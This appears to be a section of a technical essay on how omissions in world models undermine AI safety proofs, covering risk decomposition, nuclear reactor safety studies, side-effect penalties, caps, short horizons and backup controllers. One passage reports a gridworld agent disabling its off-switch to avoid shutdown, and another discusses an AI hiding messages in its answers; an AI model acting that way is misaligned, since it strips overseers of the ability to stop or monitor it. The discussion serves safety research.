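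Neither method measures how serious the remaining omissions are. The four left in the valley model might all be trivial, or one of them might be the village's wells, with damage of 108. If serious omissions tend to be easier to find, the remaining ones will mostly be minor. But this did not hold in the warfarin clinic, where both groups missed some of the most serious risks.

### What a proof is worth

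A verifier's result holds only if the model is adequate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this when an argument concludes that a catastrophe is very unlikely. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A).

The argument supplies only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Suppose a verifier proves that a plan's risk is one in a million according to the model. People think there is a 1% chance that the model lacks something important, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it does. The total is

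0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. Nearly all of the risk comes from the possible omission. A better proof that reduced the modelled risk to one in a billion would change the total by only about 0.1%, but halving the chance of an omission would nearly halve it.

Reviewers can use their lists to estimate the chance that they missed an important omission. Suppose 1 of the 16 known omissions was serious enough to change a safety verdict. If each of the 4 undiscovered omissions has the same 1 in 16 chance of being that serious, there is about a 23% chance, or 1 − (15/16)⁴, that at least one of them is. This assumes that undiscovered omissions resemble the discovered ones.

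| Chance of an important omission | Risk if there is one | Total risk, given a proved risk of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 10% | About 1 in 44 |
| 1% | 10% | About 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 10% | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 1% | 0.1% | About 1 in 90,000 |

The total depends heavily on two numbers that people can only guess. Ord and colleagues accept this, but argue that even crude guesses can change how people should regard a tiny probability. They use retractions as a rough guide to how often scientific arguments fail. A study of biomedical journals estimated that 0.1% to 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Serious flaws are probably more common, because many never lead to a retraction.

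Ord and colleagues also divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations, any of which can fail. A computer-checked proof nearly eliminates errors in the calculations, but an omission is a fault in the model or the theory. Lord Kelvin, for example, estimated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had yet discovered, so checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the omission.

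Ord and colleagues mainly examine the safety of particle colliders. One analysis estimated that the risk of a collider at Brookhaven in the United States creating dangerous "strange matter" was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. The analysis had about 30 steps, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of error in each would give a 0.3% chance that it was flawed. It was in fact flawed, because it relied partly on the Earth and other bodies having survived natural collisions for billions of years. People could not have observed anything else, since they would not exist if the Earth had been destroyed. The collider ran for five years before anyone corrected the error. The corrected estimate was still below one in a trillion per year, so a flawed argument does not necessarily mean that the danger is real.

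Improving the estimate doesn't solve the problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist at a conference put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider below 10⁻⁴⁰. The chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than 10⁻⁴⁰.

One objection is that uncertainty about an argument could also mean that the risk is lower than stated. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible in general, but if the stated risk is one in a billion, almost any other value would be higher. Another objection is that every argument might be flawed, so the method would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply that without a plausible mechanism for harm, refusing to drop the pencil is just as likely to cause a disaster as dropping it, so the two risks cancel out. An AI plan that affects an entire valley offers many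 plausible mechanisms for harm, so its risks could not be dismissed this way.

People can reduce the risk from a flawed argument by adding an independent one. The safety case for the Large Hadron Collider used three arguments: any black holes would decay, stable ones would probably keep an electric charge and so would already have done harm in nature, and dense stars would not have survived if the dangerous kind existed. Each argument matters only if the previous ones fail. Two proofs that rely on the same world model provide much less protection, since one omission can undermine both.

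### A per-step error rate

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a different allowance for model error in a footnote. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a plan that takes n steps and a world model that is wrong with probability at most e in each step. If a verifier proves that the plan is safe according to the model, people should believe that it will be safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − e)ⁿ.

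With e = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. To reach 99% over the same number of steps, e would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Both percentages are lower bounds, because a model can be wrong at one step without making the plan unsafe. Dalrymple and colleagues offer the rule only as a very simple example of how a guarantee can reflect uncertainty about the model.

The rule works well for errors that occur independently, such as occasional sensor faults, but an omission is permanent. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has a gap that makes it wrong at every step, and that it is otherwise always right. The chance of an error at any one step is still 0.001, but the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is 99.9%, rather than the 37% it would be if errors were independent. The rule's lower bound remains true but is far too pessimistic. If the gap exists,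 the model will be wrong at every step, and a longer run will not average the error out.

The rule can also make people overconfident if they estimate e from past records. The farm's records show no damage to the wells at pumping rates up to 4. The estimate of e from these records is 0, which gives 100% confidence over any number of steps. The planner then chooses a rate of 10, where the damage occurs every season. Further records of the farm's benefit would not correct the estimate. To use the rule safely, people would need an error rate for the plan the planner will choose, and for everything they want to protect.

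The decomposition suits omissions better, because it treats an omission as one possibility that affects the whole plan. But P(X | not A) also depends on the planner. Damage to the village's wells exceeds 48 only at pumping rates above 8. A rate drawn at random between 0 and 10 has a 20% chance of exceeding 8, but the planner picks such a rate every time. An estimate of P(X | not A) based on ordinary farming would therefore be too low.

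### Benchmarks for world models

A good benchmark could help people estimate how often a type of world model fails. But in *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2026) conclude that no existing benchmark is adequate for assessing a world model for safety-critical use. VBench, for example, measures the visual quality and smoothness of generated video but not whether the scenes obey physical laws. VideoPhy and PhyGenBench test physical common sense, and WorldArena also measures how useful a model is for training and testing robots. Zhang and colleagues note that a model can score highly and still reason poorly about physics or perform badly when conditions change.

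The brief mainly concerns models learned from images, video and sensor data. Models that experts can read and audit may be easier to evaluate, but anyone building a benchmark to test them for omissions would also have to know which factors a complete model should contain.

A developer can also hide an omission by using the same world model for training and testing. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a model understates the risk of skidding in rain. A vehicle trained in it learns to drive too fast, then scores well because the test contains the same mistake. Zhang and colleagues recommend that people independent of the developer choose the test conditions, and that regulators keep requiring rigorous field tests until better methods exist.

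### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear engineers have tried for half a century to estimate the effect of accidents missing from their analyses. The Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975, used fault trees and event trees to calculate the risk from American nuclear power plants. An event tree starts from an initial failure and branches into what might happen next. The NRC later asked seven experts to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged its methods sound but wrote that "we are certain that the error bands are understated".

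The study estimated the probability of a core melt with an uncertainty of a factor of 5 either way. Lewis and colleagues considered this uncertainty too small but could not say by how much. They also could not tell whether the estimate itself was too high or too low. They attributed the narrow error bands mainly to poor data and faulty statistics, including a failure to carry uncertainties through the whole calculation. They listed completeness separately, as a "nagging" issue that could have made the estimates too low.

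Overconfidence may have contributed. Slovic and colleagues link the finding to experiments in which people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the true value. The true value fell outside 20% to 50% of these ranges, rather than the expected 2%. But error bars that are too narrow don't imply that the central estimate is too low. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which also drew on reviews by the electricity industry's research institute, concluded that the study's error bars were most likely too narrow by a factor of 13 and its average risk too high by a factor of 12.

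Lewis and colleagues thought that no fault tree or event tree could be mathematically complete. They asked instead whether analysts could show with reasonable assurance that they had left out only small contributions to the risk. They called a contribution significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. By this standard, nobody had found a significant new accident sequence in the three years since the study appeared.

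They also looked at the operating record. If the study had missed a major type of accident, early signs of it might have appeared during several hundred reactor-years of operation, but they knew of none, except possibly the Browns Ferry fire. Some members inferred that unidentified accidents would multiply the risk by a small factor at most. One member, Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could be so confident about a system as complex as a nuclear plant.

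In January 1979, the NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's executive summary and agreed that the study's peer review had been inadequate. That March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a small loss of coolant that its operators misunderstood. The study had included this kind of accident. It had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important sources of risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this finding.

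### Completeness uncertainty

The NRC's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017) calls uncertainty about what a risk model leaves out "completeness uncertainty". It distinguishes this from uncertainty about a model's numbers and about the choice between competing models. For instance, a plant's owner may know that the risk model leaves out earthquakes or accidents during a shutdown, but other gaps are unknown.

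For a known gap, the owner can first try to show that the missing hazard does not apply to the plant. An avalanche, for example, cannot threaten a plant in the middle of a desert. If the hazard is possible, the owner can do a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome. For a fire, the analysis might assume that any fire in a room destroys all the equipment there and that nothing puts it out. If the result is still too small to affect the decision, the detailed model can leave the hazard out. Otherwise, the owner has to add the hazard to the model or narrow the proposed change so that the gap no longer matters. An owner whose model omits shutdown accidents could, for example, leave the equipment used during shutdowns unchanged.

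This procedure would work for the village's wells once someone had thought of them. The farm could assume the greatest plausible damage at each pumping rate, or keep the rate at 4 or below. It does not work for unknown gaps, and even the "worst credible outcome" is limited to what the relevant experts find believable. Drouin and colleagues leave unknown gaps to other methods, such as safety margins. The NRC also uses several layers of protection, called defence in depth, partly to compensate for what it does not know.

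It is hard to say how large the margin must be. Under the guidance, a calculated risk needs less justification when it is at least about ten times lower than the limit. A tenfold margin would not be enough for the plan with a proved risk of one in a million, because the possible omission made its total risk about a thousand times higher.

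## Planning with a model known to be incomplete

A safety margin is one way to allow for gaps that nobody has identified. AI researchers have proposed several others, including wider predictions, penalties for side effects and limits on what the planner may do. All can reduce the harm from errors in a world model, but some work only for things the model already contains.

### Sound overapproximation

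Modellers can build a sound overapproximation, a model whose predictions include whatever really happens, by listing a variable's possible values without giving them probabilities. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. For example, a model might allow a pedestrian to step in any direction.

Modellers can also leave a probability open. Suppose a plan for the farm fails in 5% of normal years and 20% of dry ones, and the chance p of a dry year is somewhere between 10% and 30%. The chance of failure is

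0.05(1 − p) + 0.20p = 0.05 + 0.15p,

which ranges from 6.5% to 9.5%. The model returns a set of probability distributions, one for each possible p, and a cautious verifier uses the worst result, 9.5%.

Ammann uses these techniques to answer the objection that nobody can model the world well enough for a safety proof. She distinguishes between a sound model, in which every statement is true, and a complete one, from which every truth follows. Safety proofs need soundness but not completeness. For example, if a safety specification limits a temperature to 50 degrees, the model can predict only that the temperature will stay below 50, without predicting its exact value.

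Her most ambitious example is a check on whether a virus can infect people. Predicting the course of an illness might take a simulation of the whole body, but she argues that ruling out infection would only require comparing every protein of the virus with every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. The check would err on the side of safety by also rejecting some useful gene therapies.

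Andrew Dickson, a critic of such proposals, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and any model of a physical system is only an approximation. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal methods to check its landing computer for design errors. But one analysis attributes only about 20% of the risk in Mars missions to software, and the check did not address the rest. Dickson also points out that DNA can harm people in more than one way. It can encode a virus, or someone could insert it directly into human cells with gene-editing tools.

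Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, supports formal verification as one method among many but thinks its advocates claim too much. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that even with a world model, someone still has to show that the model matches reality closely enough. He adds that reality is partly unknown as well as complicated. He says that about 40% of the RNA in people is unidentified, and that biologists recently found some in the gut that assembles itself into rectangles for no known purpose. He would prefer people to work directly on threat modelling, by listing what could go wrong and asking whether it would, although such a list can have omissions too.

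Ammann replies that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. She expects AI to speed up writing models, and runtime monitors to catch some of the remaining errors. She limits the claim to fields that scientists understand well and that are not chaotic, such as electricity grids and supply chains, and does not think the approach suits chatbots. These are good answers to the objection that models are imprecise, but they are weaker against omissions, because nobody has written down the assumption that an unknown factor doesn't matter.

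### Wide ranges and unlisted variables

By Ammann's definition, the farm's model is already sound, since it contains only the benefit formula, which is true. Widening its predictions doesn't help the village. If the reviewers allow the benefit to differ from the formula by up to 20, the model predicts a benefit between 30 and 70 at a pumping rate of 10. The farm gains 50, which is within that range, but the village still loses 108.

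A model can meet the formal definition of soundness and still leave things out. Dalrymple and colleagues call a simplified model a sound abstraction if, starting from a description of any real state, it allows whatever result the real system would produce from that state, as described in the model's terms. If the farm earns the same amount in a valley with working wells and in one with dry wells, the farm's model describes both valleys identically and so passes this test. A proof that the farm will gain at least 40 would hold in the real valley, but it would establish nothing about the wells.

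The virus check has the same limit. It could be entirely correct about how viruses enter cells and still give no protection against DNA that someone inserts by another route.

To be useful, the model has to limit what the system can influence. For instance, if the farm irrigated only from a sealed tank, its pump could not lower anyone's groundwater, so the reviewers would not need to know who used that groundwater. If reviewers instead assumed that any action might have any effect on things the model leaves out, the model would be sound, but no plan would pass, including one to switch off the pump.

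Some proposals for AI systems work like the sealed tank. Dalrymple and colleagues describe an AI agent that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add proved facts to a library. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that a proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI system could then only give that solution or decline to answer, so it could pass on at most one bit of information of its own choosing. This prevents it from hiding a message in its answer, but people could still use a correct answer to do harm.

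A list of permitted outputs can also protect against dangers that nobody has identified. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesis machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, but such a machine blocks only the pathogens someone has specified. Steve Omohundro, a co-author, has also described a machine that makes only sequences approved by a biosafety board. It would block unknown pathogens, along with many harmless sequences. Hatfield-Dodds objects that verifying the safety of DNA would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. This is a strong objection to a machine that has to determine whether new sequences are safe, but a machine with an approved list only has to compare them with the list.

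A limit on a plan's influence is also a claim about the world, and it is false if the plan has effects beyond that limit. But reviewers can look for ways effects could get past the limit without listing everything those effects might reach.

### Penalties for side effects

Another approach is to lower a plan's score for the changes it makes, so that designers don't have to list every possible harm. A simple version, which Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, analyse, subtracts a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

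r − β · d(s₁; s₁′).

Here r is the reward for the task, s₁ is the state after the agent's action, and s₁′ is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how much worse or different s₁ is, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Their own measure, relative reachability, is

d(s₁; s₁′) = (1/|S|) Σ max(R(s₁′; s) − R(s₁; s), 0).

The sum runs over every state s in the set S of possible states. R(x; s) measures how easily the agent can get from x to s, on a scale from 0 (impossible) to 1. If there are 10 states, and an action prevents the agent from reaching 3 that it could otherwise have reached easily, d is 3/10.

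Krakovna and colleagues tested relative reachability on a puzzle in which a box blocks the way to a goal. The short route pushes the box into a corner, where it is permanently stuck. A slightly longer route pushes it to the side, where the agent can still move it. A simpler penalty depends only on whether the agent can return to the exact baseline state. The agent cannot exactly undo either push, because it ends up on the other side of the box. Both routes therefore received the maximum penalty, and the agent took the short one. Relative reachability penalized the corner push more, because a box stuck there rules out many more future states, and the agent took the longer route.

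Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure an action's impact by its effect on goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent several auxiliary goals besides its task and replaces its reward R(s, a) with

R(s, a) − λ · Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

Qᵢ(s, a) is the total reward the agent could earn under auxiliary goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. The sums run over the auxiliary goals, and λ weights the penalty. Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. An action that leaves the first at 10 and reduces the second to 6 has a penalty of λ × 4/20, or 0.2λ.

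In tests on five small gridworlds, an agent with this penalty achieved the best outcome in all five, while an ordinary learning agent did so in only two. The auxiliary goals were random, and as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues explain that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Breaking a vase, for example, sets back every goal that involves vases.

The method also works in larger environments, though less consistently. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied it to SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which an agent can disrupt patterns of living cells. In one task, an agent with a single auxiliary goal caused 39% of the side effects of an unpenalised agent and earned 111% of its reward. In another, the penalty prevented only about a quarter of the side effects.

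Later work extends penalties to language-model agents. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several overseers and adjusts the penalty's weight after each observed loss, so it covers only harm that someone scores or observes. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents did favours for one another, some of which could harm an absent team. Penalising that harm reduced it from 43.9% to 24.1% of the favours that posed this risk, but the agents also granted fewer requests, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The designers could write this penalty because they knew about the absent team.

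### Why a penalty can miss the wells

These experiments tested whether a penalty protects things that the reward leaves out. They did not test whether it protects things missing from the model. The agent that passed all five gridworlds planned with a perfect model of them. Krakovna and colleagues also used a perfect model to calculate what would happen if the agent did nothing. In SafeLife, the reward left out the cells the researchers wanted to protect, but the agent could see them.

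A penalty computed inside a model can't reflect a change that the model does not represent. Let x again stand for the variables the model contains and z for those it lacks. The model calculates reachability and the value of each auxiliary goal from x alone. If an action changes only z, each term in the penalty compares a number with itself, so the penalty is 0. If the action also changes x, the penalty is the same whether or not z has changed. On the farm, the penalty for pumping at 10 may include its effect on the crops or the pump, but not its effect on the village's wells.

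Adding the wells to the model might not be enough. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that penalties like attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options, not other people's, so a dry well counts only to the extent that it changes what the agent could do later.

A penalty can protect an unnamed factor if the model contains a proxy, a variable that changes whenever the factor is at risk. If the farm's model included the water table, a penalty for lowering it would discourage heavy pumping and so help protect the village's wells, a neighbour's pond and anything else that depends on the water table, even if nobody had thought of it. Turner and colleagues describe a similar advantage of auxiliary goals. An agent that has learned to pursue a goal becomes sensitive to everything that affects that goal, so designers don't have to penalise each event separately.

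The proxy fails if the harm doesn't affect what it measures. If the pump leaks oil into the groundwater, the wells can become unusable without any change in the level of the water table. Broad proxies, such as total water drawn, energy used or land occupied, probably cover more unnamed factors than narrow ones, but they also penalise more plans that are harmless.

### Caps and charges

Limiting the pumping rate requires no knowledge of the village. A cap of 5 gives a true result of 34.5, compared with 32 under past practice. A cap of 7 gives the farm a benefit of 45.5 but causes damage of 27, so the true result is 18.5.

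Whether a cap is low enough depends on the rate at which damage begins. On this farm that rate is 4, but the farmer doesn't know that. Suppose damage began at another rate T, so that the damage above T was 3(u − T)². The true results would be as follows.

| Rate at which damage begins | Pumping at 4 | Cap of 5 | Cap of 7 | No cap (pumping at 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 34.5 | 18.5 | −58 |
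| 5 | 32 | 37.5 | 33.5 | −25 |
| 6 | 32 | 37.5 | 42.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 32 | 37.5 | 45.5 | 23 |

In every row, the cap of 5 does better than past practice and pumping without a cap does worse. The cap of 7 is the best choice in two rows but a serious mistake in the first.

Instead of forbidding untested rates, the farm can charge the planner for using them. Suppose it subtracts 10 from the score for every unit above 4, to allow for unknown harm. Above 4, the score becomes

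10u − u²/2 − 10(u − 4) = 40 − u²/2.

This falls as u rises, so the planner stays at 4. The true result is 32, so caution loses the farm about 2.6 compared with the best possible result. The farm's model predicts 50 from pumping at 10, so someone who sees only the model will think the charge loses the farm 18 every season and may want to reduce it. Any charge of 6 or more would keep the rate at 4, but a charge of 3 would let the planner go up to 7.

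Caps and charges can protect things that nobody has named, provided the harm begins outside the tested range. They don't help if the tested range was already harmful. If damage began at a rate of 3, past pumping at 4 would have done damage of 3 to the village every season, and the farm's records wouldn't show it. The range can also stop being safe when conditions change. If a drought made damage begin at a rate of 2, pumping at 4 would do damage of 12. The planner would have to treat a drought as an untested condition, which it can't do if its model has no variable for rainfall.

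A softer limit is to penalise the agent for moving away from a default, as Marklund and colleagues do. Their default is the set of policies that would look best without any information from the stated objective. Under Goldilocks' Law, the theorem that uses this limit, some restricted strength of optimisation does better than none. On the farm, past practice could serve as the default, though the theorem doesn't specify how close to it the agent should stay.

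### Short horizons and reversible steps

Short-term predictions usually depend on fewer assumptions than long-term ones, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving an AI system for a limited time. When the time runs out, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

How much this helps with an omission depends on what people check before they renew the approval. Pumping at 10 has a true result of −58 per season, or −580 over ten seasons. If the farm needs new approval after one season and someone asks the villagers first, the loss stops at 58. But if the verifier only checks the next season's plan against the same model, it will approve the plan every time.

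A short horizon can also make an agent miss delayed effects that its model does contain. In one of the gridworlds in *Conservative Agency*, the agent shuts down unless it disables an off-switch within the first two steps. Suppose its only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on. If the agent computes its penalty one step ahead, it compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step, and the difference is only 1 because it could still disable the switch on the next step. Comparing disabling the switch with shutting down would give a penalty of 250 at the paper's default setting. An agent with the one-step penalty disabled the switch, while a version that looked nine steps ahead left it alone.

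Reversible steps are safer because people can undo them after they notice a problem. But a model can be wrong about which steps are reversible. In the farm's model, turning the pump back down to 4 restores everything, even if salt water has permanently entered the village's wells. The farm could get better evidence by raising the rate slightly, lowering it again and asking the neighbours whether anything has stayed different. That test finds only changes that somebody notices, and it may miss slow ones.

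### Simpler backup controllers

A backup controller is a simpler system that takes over when the main one can no longer guarantee safety. In Dalrymple and colleagues' example of a self-driving car, the main system has to meet a full set of rules in the situations its world model covers. Outside those situations, the backup has to meet only a smaller set of core rules, and its own world model makes weaker assumptions about the surroundings.

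Ammann describes a version that doesn't require proof that the main controller will be safe in the long run. The verifier checks that, for at least the next two steps, the backup could still bring the system back to safety. If the main controller is about to take the system past the point where the backup could do this, the backup takes over. This makes the proof much easier, because it covers a short period and relies on a simple controller after that.

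A backup with weaker assumptions is less likely to fail because of an omission. A car that only has to stop at the roadside needs fewer facts about other drivers than one that has to cross a busy junction. But the verifier still uses a model to decide whether the backup can recover. If that model leaves out ice, the verifier may allow a speed from which the backup cannot stop the car in time.

Something also has to activate the backup. The farm could have a backup that returns the pump to a rate of 4, which would protect the wells without needing any information about them. But a monitor that tracks only the farm's benefit would never activate it.

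Doing nothing is not always a safe backup. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash. They use it to show a problem with side-effect penalties that take inaction as the baseline. The agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since a crash would have spilled it anyway. Following the road would be a better default, but they note that defining a good default for every task is hard.

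### Causal structure and safer planning

All these limits rule out some good plans, so a model that predicted side effects better would be valuable. Madapathi (2026), in *Outcome-Aware Agents*, tested whether causal structure improves these predictions in seven simulated worlds with 10 or 20 variables each. A planner used a learned model to predict the effects of six possible actions three steps ahead. It rejected every action the model predicted would be unsafe and chose the best of the rest, or took no action if none remained.

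The causal model had a separate formula for each variable and learned which other variables affected it. Three comparison models had no such structure. Madapathi scored each planner's safety violations on a scale where 0 is the rate for an oracle, which plans with the world's true rules, and 1 is the rate for a planner that predicts no change.

| Model | 10 variables | 20 variables |
|---|---|---|
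| Causal, with the variables and true links supplied | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Causal, with the variables supplied and the links learned | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| Causal, with the variables learned | 0.68 | 0.90 |

When given the right variables, the causal model produced the safest planner, though its advantage in the smaller worlds was within the noise. It did better when actions changed two variables at once, which never happened in training. On those actions in the smaller worlds, it scored 0.18, compared with 0.28 for the best alternative (lower is better).

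When the causal model had to learn its own variables, it did worse than the models without causal structure. An action on the third real variable, for example, changed the third variable inside the model, but nothing in training had made the two correspond. The model still predicted one step ahead reasonably well in the smaller worlds, but its errors grew when it had to trace the effects of a new action. Causal structure therefore doesn't reliably make up for a poor choice of variables.

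The larger worlds also give a rough measure of the harm from missing causal links. Each had 56 or 66 true links, and the causal model missed two to four of them. Supplying the true links reduced its score from 0.41 to 0.34, a difference Madapathi attributes to the missed links. There were only two such worlds, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

The planner fell far short of the oracle even with every variable and link supplied. Madapathi traces the remaining errors to noisy measurements and imperfectly learned formulas. The planner treated each prediction as exact, and Madapathi suggests adding uncertainty estimates and safety margins. The experiments did not test a model with a missing variable, where such a planner would presumably do worse.

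Madapathi also withdrew a claim in an earlier version of the paper that the causal model reduced safety violations 36-fold compared with a Transformer, a common type of neural network. The earlier causal model had learned no links between variables. It did well because every action in the test directly set either the variable that determined safety or the one that determined success, so the model never had to predict an indirect effect.
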